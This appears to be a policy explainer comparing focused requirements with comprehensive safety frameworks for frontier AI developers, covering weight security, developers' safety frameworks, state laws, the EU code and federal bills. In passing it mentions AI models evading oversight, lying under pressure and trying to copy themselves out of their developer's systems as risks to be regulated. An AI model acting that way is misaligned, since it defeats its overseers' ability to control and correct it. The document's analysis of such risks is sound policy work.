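# Focused Requirements or Comprehensive Frameworks for Governing Frontier AI Safety

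## What focused requirements and comprehensive frameworks are

Frontier AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. A government can take two broad approaches to making these companies limit severe risks. A focused requirement obliges a developer to take one specified safety measure or reach one specified result, and is written so that an outsider can check compliance. A comprehensive framework requires the developer to identify, assess, reduce and govern a range of severe risks, but lets it choose most of the methods. Several developers wrote such frameworks for themselves before any law required one. Regulators of factories, food and hospitals have faced much the same choice for decades, and most of the evidence on how the two approaches perform comes from those fields.

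Lawmakers usually identify frontier developers by how much computing power they use to train a model, and some laws add a revenue test. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, while a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, set it at 10²⁶. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, point out that computing power is only a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are themselves only a proxy for risk. They treat the threshold as a first filter for deciding whose models need a closer look.

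The main risks are that a model helps someone make a biological or chemical weapon or mount a damaging cyberattack, or that people lose the ability to direct, change or shut down the model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a review of twelve companies' policies by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also lists automated AI research among the most common concerns, because it could produce dangerous abilities faster than anyone can oversee them. Definitions vary widely in how severe an outcome must be to count. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, sets the threshold for "catastrophic risk" at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) sets it at 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in damage, but calls the figure somewhat arbitrary.

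### One duty, written two ways

Theft of model weights shows the difference between the approaches. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Many safeguards are also in the weights, so a thief could remove them and distribute an unrestricted copy, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns. A thief would also avoid the cost of training and could run the model cheaply. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, cited a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, compared with less than half a cent for such a model to process a thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). It also identified at least one case in which one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked irreversibly.

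RAND's report sets out five security levels, and it defines each by the attacker that a system should be able to stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs and Level 2 most opportunistic professionals. Level 3 covers criminal syndicates and disloyal employees, Level 4 the routine operations of the leading state hackers, and Level 5 the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority. A focused requirement could lean on this scale:

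> A frontier developer shall keep the weights of every covered model in systems that meet Security Level 3, and shall have an independent tester confirm this every year.

An inspector would then work through a list of measures, which for RAND's Level 3 include central storage of the weights, approval by more than one person for sensitive access, continuous penetration testing and a programme against insider threats.

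A comprehensive framework would handle the same danger more loosely:

> A frontier developer shall assess the risk of theft of its model weights, take measures in proportion to that risk, and review both every year.

Here the inspector reads the developer's assessment and asks whether it is reasonable. The policies METR collected illustrate the range of answers. Microsoft commits to protecting its high-risk models against most cybercrime groups and insiders. Meta promises to protect models in its most dangerous category against hacking "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale, recommending Level 2 for a model that crosses its first threshold for help with weapons or cyberattacks and Level 3 for one that has substantially accelerated AI research. It recommends Level 4 for a model that could fully automate such research, though it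 says the whole field would have to adopt that level together.

The focused version is difficult in practice because a law can only name a standard that exists. RAND offered its levels for information and said that they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The nearest thing to a standard for the top level is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026). A non-profit task force prepared it with security staff from several AI companies, as a set of additions to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. Some of its clauses are very specific and checkable. For example, connections between sites must pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, each with a named federal validation, and a physical limit must cap how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Other questions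 remain open, including whether a private company can vet its own staff well enough without government help. The draft also covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware.

The two versions also differ in what they cover. A developer that secures its model weights can still lose the know-how behind them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a brief conversation may be enough to reveal some of it, and RAND needed a separate five-level scale for that problem. A lawmaker who had written the focused requirement would need a second one for know-how, while a general duty to manage the risk of theft could cover both.

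### Four distinctions that people run together

A duty can be narrow, specific, measurable or binding without having the other three properties, but people arguing about the two approaches often treat all four as one.

Focused requirements differ from comprehensive frameworks most directly in scope. A focused requirement addresses a single hazard or safeguard, such as the storage of model weights, while a comprehensive framework addresses everything that might lead to a catastrophe.

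Requirements vary in specificity, from rules to principles. Schuett and colleagues illustrate the difference with driving. A speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule, because the lawmaker has decided in advance what drivers must do. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a principle, because each driver must judge what is reasonable, and a court may later disagree. They place individual requirements on a spectrum between the two and think it oversimplifies to describe a whole regime as one or the other. They put the security of model weights near the middle, because the details are complicated and the field is young, but national security agencies already know a lot about preventing theft. A duty can also become more specific as it moves down the legal hierarchy. A statute might require adequate protection of weights, a regulator might specify which attackers to protect against, and a standards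 body might specify details down to the encryption devices.

Duties also differ in how they are checked. Some depend on a metric, a measured quantity that triggers the duty or determines whether the developer has met it. Others, including many narrow duties, depend on someone's judgement. "Hire a competent outside team each year to try to steal the weights" is a narrow duty, but someone has to judge whether the team was competent. Even Security Level 3 depends on an opinion about what would "likely" stop a criminal syndicate. RAND says that determining which real systems conform to its levels is challenging and even controversial. Its experts largely agreed about Levels 1 and 2 but disagreed widely about the top levels. Some thought the Level 3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best-equipped states.

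Broad frameworks can also contain metrics. METR quotes the risk policy of xAI, the developer of Grok, which allows a model to be released if it lies in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure. A numerical criterion can still be lenient, since a model that lied 49 percent of the time would pass this one. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk. Microsoft has chosen qualitative thresholds instead because, it says, they leave room for different models while the science is still immature.

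The last distinction is whether a rule is legally binding, which is separate from how precise it is. SB 53, for example, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework, but leaves much of the content to them. A framework that a company volunteered in 2023 could therefore read almost identically to one that it files today under a statute, and the difference would show only if the company failed to follow its framework.

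### The National Academies' grid

Scholars of regulation have their own terms for these choices, which studies from other industries also use. The most careful version is the National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter of a 2018 US report on safety rules for high-hazard industries. It covers only binding commands and classifies them in two ways. A command can concern either means (an action the firm must take) or ends (a result it must reach or avoid). It can also target either one contributor to the problem (micro) or the ultimate problem itself (macro).

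Car regulation illustrates the second question. US regulators divide road safety into parts and have issued hundreds of micro-level standards for lights, brakes, stability and the protection of passengers. For fuel economy, they set an average for a manufacturer's whole fleet and let the manufacturer decide what to do about weight, engines and aerodynamics. The fuel rule is macro and also numerical, which is one more reason to treat scope and measurement separately.

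The table gives the grid with an invented AI rule in each cell.

| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Micro | **Micro-means:** two authorised employees must approve every copy of a model's weights | **Micro-ends:** a model must refuse at least 99 percent of the requests in a named test on biological weapons |
| Macro | **Macro-means:** a developer must write, publish and carry out a plan to find and reduce catastrophic risks | **Macro-ends:** a developer must pay for the damage if its model contributes to a catastrophe |

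Focused requirements belong in the top row. A comprehensive framework is a macro-means rule, usually called management-based regulation. It requires firms to plan for and manage their own risks, but the regulator does not prescribe particular measures or results. Such rules let firms choose their own technology and safeguards but are quite inflexible about procedure, so a firm may not skip the risk analysis, the written plan or the periodic review. Macro-ends rules such as liability fit neither approach, because they cover the whole problem without requiring any particular plan or precaution.

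Common labels do not map consistently onto the grid. According to the National Academies, "performance-based regulation" usually means micro-ends rules, but some professionals use it for management systems. Schuett and colleagues group performance-based, outcome-based, goal-based and management-based regulation together under principles because all are less specific than rules, though they acknowledge that some scholars see real differences among them. So when a study reports that performance-based rules worked, the label alone does not show what firms had to do. In *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), the law professor Cary Coglianese and the computer scientist Colton Crum apply the grid to AI, calling micro-level rules "guardrails" and management-based ones "leashes". They favour leashes but would still expect an AI-assisted braking system to pass an ordinary brake test.

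Duties to disclose information can fall in different cells depending on their purpose. A requirement that a developer publish its safety framework is micro-means if the purpose is to let customers compare products, but macro-means if the purpose is to make the developer confront its own risks. The National Academies observe that regulators tend to combine rules that require management systems with narrower rules for particular sources of risk.

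### What a developer's safety framework contains

In AI, a comprehensive framework is usually a document called a safety framework, in which a developer explains how it manages severe risks. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company published one that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies committed to publishing one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had published one.

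*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* divides these frameworks into four activities, which are identifying risks, assessing them, mitigating them, and governing the process. Under OpenAI's framework as of 2025, for example, the company identifies a way a model could do severe harm, such as helping a novice with basic technical training create a known biological threat. It then sets a capability threshold for that harm, a level of ability at which stronger safeguards are supposed to apply, and tests its models for signs that they are near it. A model that crosses the threshold, which OpenAI labels "High", must have adequate safeguards before release and tighter security during development. At a higher threshold, "Critical", safeguards apply during development whether or not the company plans a release. An internal safety group reviews and approves the company's account of how the harm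 could occur. When the rubric appeared, there was no universal standard for acceptable risk, so each developer set its own.

METR uses a finer division, into nine elements, and counted how many of the twelve policies included each.

| Element | What the developer sets out | Policies that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment mitigations | Safeguards against misuse of a released model | 12 |
| Accountability | Internal and external checks that the company follows its policy | 12 |
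| Updates | When and how the policy may change | 12 |
| Security of model weights | Protection against theft or leaks | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | Levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When the company will hold back a model | 9 |
| Timing of evaluations | When and how often it tests models | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | When it will stop building a model | 8 |
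| Full elicitation | Testing hard enough to bring out everything a model can do | 7 |

The gaps matter. A capability threshold protects nobody if weak tests make a model look less capable than it is, and five of the twelve policies had nothing on eliciting a model's full capabilities. Four gave no conditions under which the company would stop developing a model. A policy can also include an element without applying it to catastrophic risks. Cohere's policy, for example, concentrates on matters such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs. METR counted only what the documents contain, so its counts don't show what the companies do.

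### Terms for reading the evidence

Studies differ greatly in how well they can show whether either approach reduces harm. For example, a health ministry might want to know whether a hand-washing target for staff reduces hospital infections.

The most reliable method is a randomised trial. The ministry draws lots among forty hospitals, gives the target to twenty and compares infections a year later. Because chance decided which hospitals got the target, differences in staffing, patients and management should roughly even out between the groups. The trial would not by itself show whether the result holds for other kinds of organisation, a question researchers call external validity.

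Governments rarely decide at random who must obey a law, so most research on regulation is observational, meaning that researchers compare groups they did not assign. Here, they would compare hospitals that already have a hand-washing target with hospitals that do not. Such a comparison can mislead in several ways.

Confounding occurs when the groups differ in something else that affects the result. If the hospitals with a target also employ more nurses per patient, the extra nurses may account for the lower infection rate.

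Selection is a problem because the way groups form can make them different from the start. If hospitals volunteer for the target, the volunteers will tend to be those whose managers already worried about infections, and they might have done better than other hospitals even without it. The same problem can affect any comparison between companies that chose to adopt a safety policy and companies that did not.

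Regression to the mean appears when someone singles out extreme cases. Say the ministry imposes the target on the ten hospitals with the most infections last year. One of them normally has about 20 cases a year but had 30 through bad luck. It will probably fall back towards 20 next year whatever the ministry does, and people will credit the target.

A background trend is a change that was happening anyway. If better catheters are cutting infections by 5 percent a year everywhere, anyone who simply compares infection rates before and after the target was set will count that improvement as an effect of the target.

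Researchers often account for background trends with difference-in-differences, a method that compares changes instead of levels. For example, infections per thousand patients might fall from 20 to 12 in a region that adopts the target, and from 18 to 15 in a neighbouring region that does not. The first region improved by 8, but 3 of those would probably have come anyway, so the estimated effect is 5. The subtraction removes lasting differences between the regions and any trend they share. It works only if the two would have moved in parallel without the target. Nobody can observe that directly, so researchers usually check whether the regions moved together in earlier years. If the first region adopted its target because it had just had an unusually bad year, the two would not have moved in parallel, and part of the 5 is regression to the mean.

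## What laws and bills ask of frontier developers

By December 2026, three American states had enacted laws that require frontier developers to write safety frameworks, and the European Union had a code of practice on many of the same subjects. Each combines a comprehensive duty to manage catastrophic risk with several focused duties, such as a deadline for reporting incidents. They differ mainly in which focused duties they include and in whether anyone outside the company may judge the framework itself. Congress had not passed an equivalent law, though several bills and outlines had been proposed.

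### California's SB 53

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, followed a failed bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and placed duties on the operators of computing clusters. CSIS, a Washington think tank, compared nine laws, bills and codes in *Toward a Federal Framework* and found that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York revived the shutdown requirement. After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report on frontier AI policy, and SB 53 follows its recommendations. An analysis for the California Assembly called SB 53 "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047 because it relies on transparency to keep developers accountable. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves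 to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full text of the law, which defines two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

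The comprehensive duty applies only to large developers, which must write, publish, implement and comply with a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including capability thresholds, the safeguards that follow from them, reviews before a model's release or extensive internal use, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. The developer must review the framework every year. The legislature found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks, but it made the practice compulsory because not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

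Most of the other duties are focused. Every frontier developer must publish a short report by the time it releases a new model, listing facts such as the languages the model supports and any restrictions on its use. A large developer must add summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outsiders took part in them. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risk from internal use, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Frontier developers may not retaliate against risk-management staff who report a serious danger or a breach of the law. A large developer must also give those staff an anonymous internal reporting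 channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

The focused duties therefore apply to some companies that the framework duty does not cover. A start-up that spent heavily on training but has little revenue must report an incident within 15 days, though it needs no framework. It would not face the law's civil penalty for failing to report, because that penalty applies only to large developers. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek it.

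The effect of a focused duty also depends on its definitions. If thieves copy a developer's model weights but nobody has yet been harmed, SB 53 does not require the developer to report the theft, because it defines the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The EU's code gives the developer five days to report the same theft.

### New York, Illinois and Connecticut

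Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version adopts California's thresholds for computing power and revenue. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, identifies two main differences from SB 53. New York requires a more detailed framework and allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when lives are in imminent danger. Legislators also removed the original bill's whistleblower protections. CSIS calls this a missed opportunity, since such protections cost little and can give early warning of danger.

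Illinois's SB 315 has the same reporting deadlines as California's law and protects whistleblowers. Its main addition is an independent audit of compliance, which developers must undergo every year from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey of the new requirements. California's legislators added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote, and New York's dropped theirs after fierce opposition. In both states, developers now decide whether to bring in an outside evaluator and must disclose whether they did.

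Connecticut's law is narrower. Tam describes it as focused on internal mechanisms for reporting risks and on whistleblower protection, which makes it the closest of the four state laws to purely focused requirements. Such measures can reveal what employees already know about a danger, but they do much less to uncover dangers that nobody in the company has looked for, which is the main purpose of a comprehensive framework.

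### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep them secure. The Act states these duties broadly, and a voluntary code of practice supplies the detail. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code's safety chapter. Meta declined, so it must show the European Commission that it complies with the Act by other adequate means. According to Kodama and Chen, the signatories' duties apply from August 2025 and enforcement starts in August 2026.

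The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations covers many more models than California's threshold of 10²⁶. CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 counted three models above California's threshold and about fifteen between the two. The EU can also apply the same rules to a model below its threshold if it judges the model risky enough.

The comprehensive part of the safety chapter covers weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations, loss of control and harmful manipulation, the last of which the American state laws leave out. The focused part is more demanding than its American counterparts. Developers must have qualified outsiders evaluate each new frontier model, unless it is at least as safe as one already assessed or they cannot find suitable experts. The code recommends giving these evaluators at least 20 business days with the model before release. The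 deadline for reporting an incident ranges from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious damage to health, rights, property or the environment. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks and, within 60 days of resolving the incident, a final report with a root cause analysis. Signatories also promise not to retaliate against employees who report risks to the authorities.

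The code's security duty combines the two approaches. The developer sets its own "security goal", which specifies the attackers it intends to stop, and chooses measures to meet it. But the goal must at least cover insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state. A model that tries to copy itself out of the company's systems counts as an insider. The attackers in this minimum are much the same as those at Level 3 of RAND's scale.

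### Who decides whether the safeguards are adequate

Under SB 53, whether a large developer in California has complied can depend on what it promised in its own framework. For example, two developers might each have a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. The first has promised to hold back any such model until outside testers have tried and failed to get past its safeguards, while the second has promised only that senior managers will review the safeguards before release. Both have described their approach, as SB 53 requires. If each releases its model after a short management meeting, the first has broken its framework and could be liable for a penalty, while the second has complied.

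SB 53 makes a developer's promises enforceable without setting a minimum for them. The attorney general could sue over a framework that ignored one of the ten topics, but the law gives no official the power to reject a framework because its safeguards are weak. A developer may also weaken its promises, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The law does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that describes weak safeguards as strong ones risks breaking the law. The legislature seems to have understood these limits, since it acknowledged in its findings that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

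A compliance audit would not solve the problem. If the second developer were in Illinois, its auditor could confirm that the managers had met and find nothing wrong.

The EU goes further by making adequacy a legal question. The code requires "appropriate" security measures and "adequate" resources for evaluators, and the Commission is responsible for enforcement. A developer first judges what is appropriate, but that judgement isn't necessarily final.

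### Federal proposals in 2026

The US government already intervenes in model releases without a statute that says when it may do so. In June 2026, the White House set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government access to their models before release. But in an August policy paper, the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote that the administration was regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria. In September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. The Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and mostly about measures such as internal and external safety audits.

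Most proposals before Congress would have someone other than the developer decide what is safe enough, but they differ on who.

#### Standards set by the government

On 16 September, ARI (2026) and many other organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, asked Senate leaders to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. They argued that voluntary commitments go only as far as companies allow and that greater transparency will not be enough without binding rules. They also asked for mandatory independent audits and for stronger state laws to be preserved. The letter does not specify what the standards should contain, so it is compatible with either focused requirements or a stricter version of the framework duty.

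*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy outline that names no author, objects that companies now decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. It proposes a common scale of hazard levels, modelled on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels used in laboratories. Federal agencies would define the levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, attach required safeguards to each, and publish the scale within six months. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies and test whether each model had the safeguards for its level. Companies could face civil liability for knowingly concealing serious risks in high-risk military and intelligence work.

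This would turn the most important choices in a safety framework, the capability thresholds and their safeguards, into focused requirements. The government would make those choices, and the examiners would have specific requirements to check. The government would also have to decide within six months what counts as dangerous in each category, which companies still define differently in their own policies.

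Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a broader outline on 7 October. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, the outline would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write standards for AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm. Government and independent experts would test models continuously, and auditors would check that developers met federal safeguards before releasing a covered model. Developers would have to report incidents such as the failure of a critical safeguard. The outline also covers issues well beyond catastrophic risk, including child safety and human oversight of decisions about jobs, health care and credit.

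The libertarian Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI* praises the outline for using NIST, whose standards are usually voluntary, flexible and written with industry, and so seem less likely to become heavy-handed rules. It criticizes the outline for not addressing the patchwork of state laws, which it expects to harm companies, and warns against the more restrictive approach it sees in Europe. Its praise for using NIST may be misplaced, because the standards would be effectively mandatory if auditors must confirm before release that a developer meets the federal safeguards.

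#### Licensed verifiers

H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, would give much of the judgement to private organisations. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July. As the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains, duties would accumulate over three tiers:

- Every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department.
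- Developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, with revenue above $50 million, would also publish a framework and undergo a yearly audit of whether they followed it. The under secretary would set minimum requirements for these frameworks.
- Developers that had spent at least $10 billion, with revenue above $5 billion, would also retain a licensed "independent verification organisation" to judge whether their safeguards were good enough.

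The bill therefore has an auditor check whether the developer kept its promises and a verifier judge whether the promises and safeguards are adequate, two questions that the state laws combine. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines adequate mitigation as enough to make a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. This standard is so open that two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and a model with enormous anticipated benefits could pass despite a considerable chance of catastrophe. Each verifier would propose its own benchmarks and metrics when applying for a licence, and the under secretary would have to revoke the licence if new technology made those methods obsolete.

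A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model provisionally for 45 days or, after a written finding, do so for 90 days, which could be renewed. Defying such an order could cost a developer $10 million per violation per day. The bill also broadens California's definition of a reportable incident, so a developer would have to report a theft of model weights even if nobody was hurt.

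The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte said the bill would create a uniform national standard and avoid a patchwork of state rules. As introduced, it would have stopped states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Its stated targets were the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the sponsors' earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, the best federal proposal so far, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so much state law.

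#### A numerical test before a judge

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises a draft bill that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has shared with members of Congress. Under the bill, covered developers would have to publish a safety plan, check their models for severe dangers, report major incidents and protect whistleblowers. Registered outside evaluators would regularly review each developer and its models. Only the Commerce Department could block a model, and it would first have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

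The test is less precise than its figures suggest, because it specifies how severe a harm must be but not how likely, and nobody can measure a harm that has not happened. Suppose evaluators estimate a one in a thousand chance that a model will help someone kill 10,000 people next year. The possible toll is far above 50, but the expected toll is only 10. One judge might find a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths, while another might consider the danger too remote. Baker Botts also points out that no incident the leading companies have recently disclosed did damage on this scale, so a court would have no precedent.

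In a framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) argued that transparency alone is not enough for advanced AI. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* quotes the company as expecting capabilities to improve rapidly within months and wanting governance to keep pace. Anthropic would support Congress overriding state laws only if the federal law were at least as strong as its own proposal.

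In an outline on 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. He proposed mandatory safety thresholds, evaluators with "employee-like access" to companies, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to build its successor. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, replied that slowing down was not enough and that Congress should ban AI too powerful for people to control.

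### Where the proposals stand

None of these proposals had become law by 4 December 2026. The table sets them beside the laws already enacted.

| Instrument | Comprehensive duty | Main focused duties | Who judges whether safeguards are adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Write, publish and follow a framework | Incident reports in 15 days; whistleblower protection | The developer |
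| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same, in more detail | Incident reports in 72 hours | The developer |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Write, publish and follow a framework | Incident reports in 15 days; yearly audit; whistleblower protection | The developer |
| Connecticut's law | None | Internal risk reporting; whistleblower protection | Nobody |
| EU code of practice (enforcement from August 2026) | Assess and manage four kinds of risk | Incident reports in 2 to 15 days; outside evaluation; whistleblower protection | The developer, then the Commission |
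| H.R. 9925, as introduced | Framework that meets federal minimums | Incident reports; yearly audit | Licensed verifiers, for the largest developers |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Publish a safety plan | Incident reports; outside review; whistleblower protection | Outside evaluators; a judge, if the government wants to block a model |
| Unsigned hazard-level outline | None | Safeguards fixed for each hazard level | Federal agencies and examiners |
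| Cantwell's outline | None | Federal safeguards; audit before release; incident reports | NIST and auditors |

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House referred H.R. 9925 to two committees on 23 July, the day it was introduced. Trahan's rewritten version of 19 November would override only weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). She may have lost Obernolte as a partner because of the change. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that he is not formally on the new bill, though the two are still talking. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in January will lapse.

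Hashim and colleagues compare the revised FRONTIER bill with two newer ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with two Democratic sponsors and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside companies and require models to meet government-set standards. It would also let a federal agency limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three and FRONTIER the least prescriptive, because FRONTIER contains no binding federal safety standards. But most of SAFE's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which they consider a very long wait.

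Senate leaders have discussed a less specific duty. In September, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported talks on a bill that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Reuters could not establish what would count as reasonable. Trump suggested at the time that he would not sign new AI rules because existing powers were adequate. The Senate left for its pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive package.

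Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections and will take control in January, which could make Cantwell chair of the Commerce Committee. To enact a law, they will still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for bipartisan legislation but describes its scope and timing as uncertain. Meanwhile, the White House's SI Force has made a focused demand that frontier developers hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

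## Theoretical arguments for each approach

Supporters of broad frameworks usually argue that nobody yet understands frontier AI well enough to list its dangers. Supporters of focused requirements doubt that companies will do much to meet a duty that outsiders cannot check. Both arguments are much older than AI, and each holds only under certain conditions.

### The case for broad frameworks

Regulators have to generalise when they write rules. According to Coglianese and Crum, generalising works when products are fairly stable and people understand what makes them dangerous. AI meets these conditions poorly. Models differ in design, training data and use, developers keep changing them, and a failure can come from the hardware, the software, the data or the training. A rule aimed at one cause may not address the others. For example, a government could ban developers from using race as a variable,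 but a model could still learn to discriminate using people's postcodes. The ban might also stop the developer from checking for this discrimination.

Regulators also know less than developers. They have to know which precautions work before they can write a detailed rule, whereas a broad duty leaves the developer to find out. Schuett and colleagues think it is much easier to judge whether a company's practices are adequate than to specify adequate practices in advance. They also expect a broad duty to encourage better safeguards, since a company that must install a prescribed measure gains little by inventing a better one.

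Part of this case is weaker for frontier developers than for AI in general. Coglianese and Crum discuss AI uses from film recommendations to self-driving cars, and they draw on industries such as food and chemicals, where every plant is different. A frontier AI law covers a handful of companies that build similar general-purpose models, so a regulator could get to know each of them well. The speed of change is a more serious obstacle than the differences between companies.

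The computing threshold in SB 1047, the California bill vetoed in September 2024, shows how quickly a technical rule can become outdated. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025), the bill's supporters chose 10²⁶ operations as a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model that improves its answers by using more computing power while it works on a question. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding but almost certainly fell below the threshold. Training compute is also difficult to define. For example, if engineers restart a failed training run from a saved copy, someone must decide whether the repeated work counts, and a company near the threshold will prefer the answer that keeps it below.

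Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead identify developers by a measure such as annual spending on AI research, and regulate each company's activities as a whole. That would cover problems such as insider sabotage, which model tests cannot detect. But their example shows only that a technical trigger can become outdated quickly, and many focused duties do not depend on one. o1 did not weaken the case for requiring two employees to approve every copy of a model's weights.

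Another argument for breadth is that focused requirements don't oblige developers to manage risks they don't list. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of models that can read very long documents. A developer might test what its model learned about biology in training, then discover that users can make the model dangerous by giving it the right papers to read. The paper recommends that developers and outsiders look for unforeseen risks through open-ended red teaming, in which testers probe a model without a fixed list of risks.

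Campos and colleagues propose a framework that is broad but relies heavily on numbers. A developer first sets a risk tolerance, such as a 10 percent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. It then estimates which test results would indicate that much danger, and how well its safeguards must work once a model reaches those results. If the next model scores higher on tests of dangerous capabilities, the developer must either strengthen its safeguards or admit that it is accepting more risk. Campos and colleagues think regulators should ideally set the tolerance, as they do in US aviation, where catastrophic failures must occur less than once per billion flight hours.

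However, a broad duty does not guarantee that anyone will look for unlisted risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that companies mostly kept to preset categories, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and that only Meta committed to scanning for new risks after release. To make developers search for unknown dangers, lawmakers may therefore need a focused requirement, such as a minimum number of days for outside testers to explore each new model.

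### The case for focused requirements

Focused requirements are usually easier and cheaper to enforce. An inspector could check the two-employee rule by comparing a log of copies with a log of approvals. The same inspector would need biologists, access to the model and perhaps weeks of testing to decide whether a company had managed its biological risks reasonably, and the company's experts might still disagree. Schuett and colleagues also say that specific rules give companies more legal certainty, because companies know in advance what will satisfy the law.

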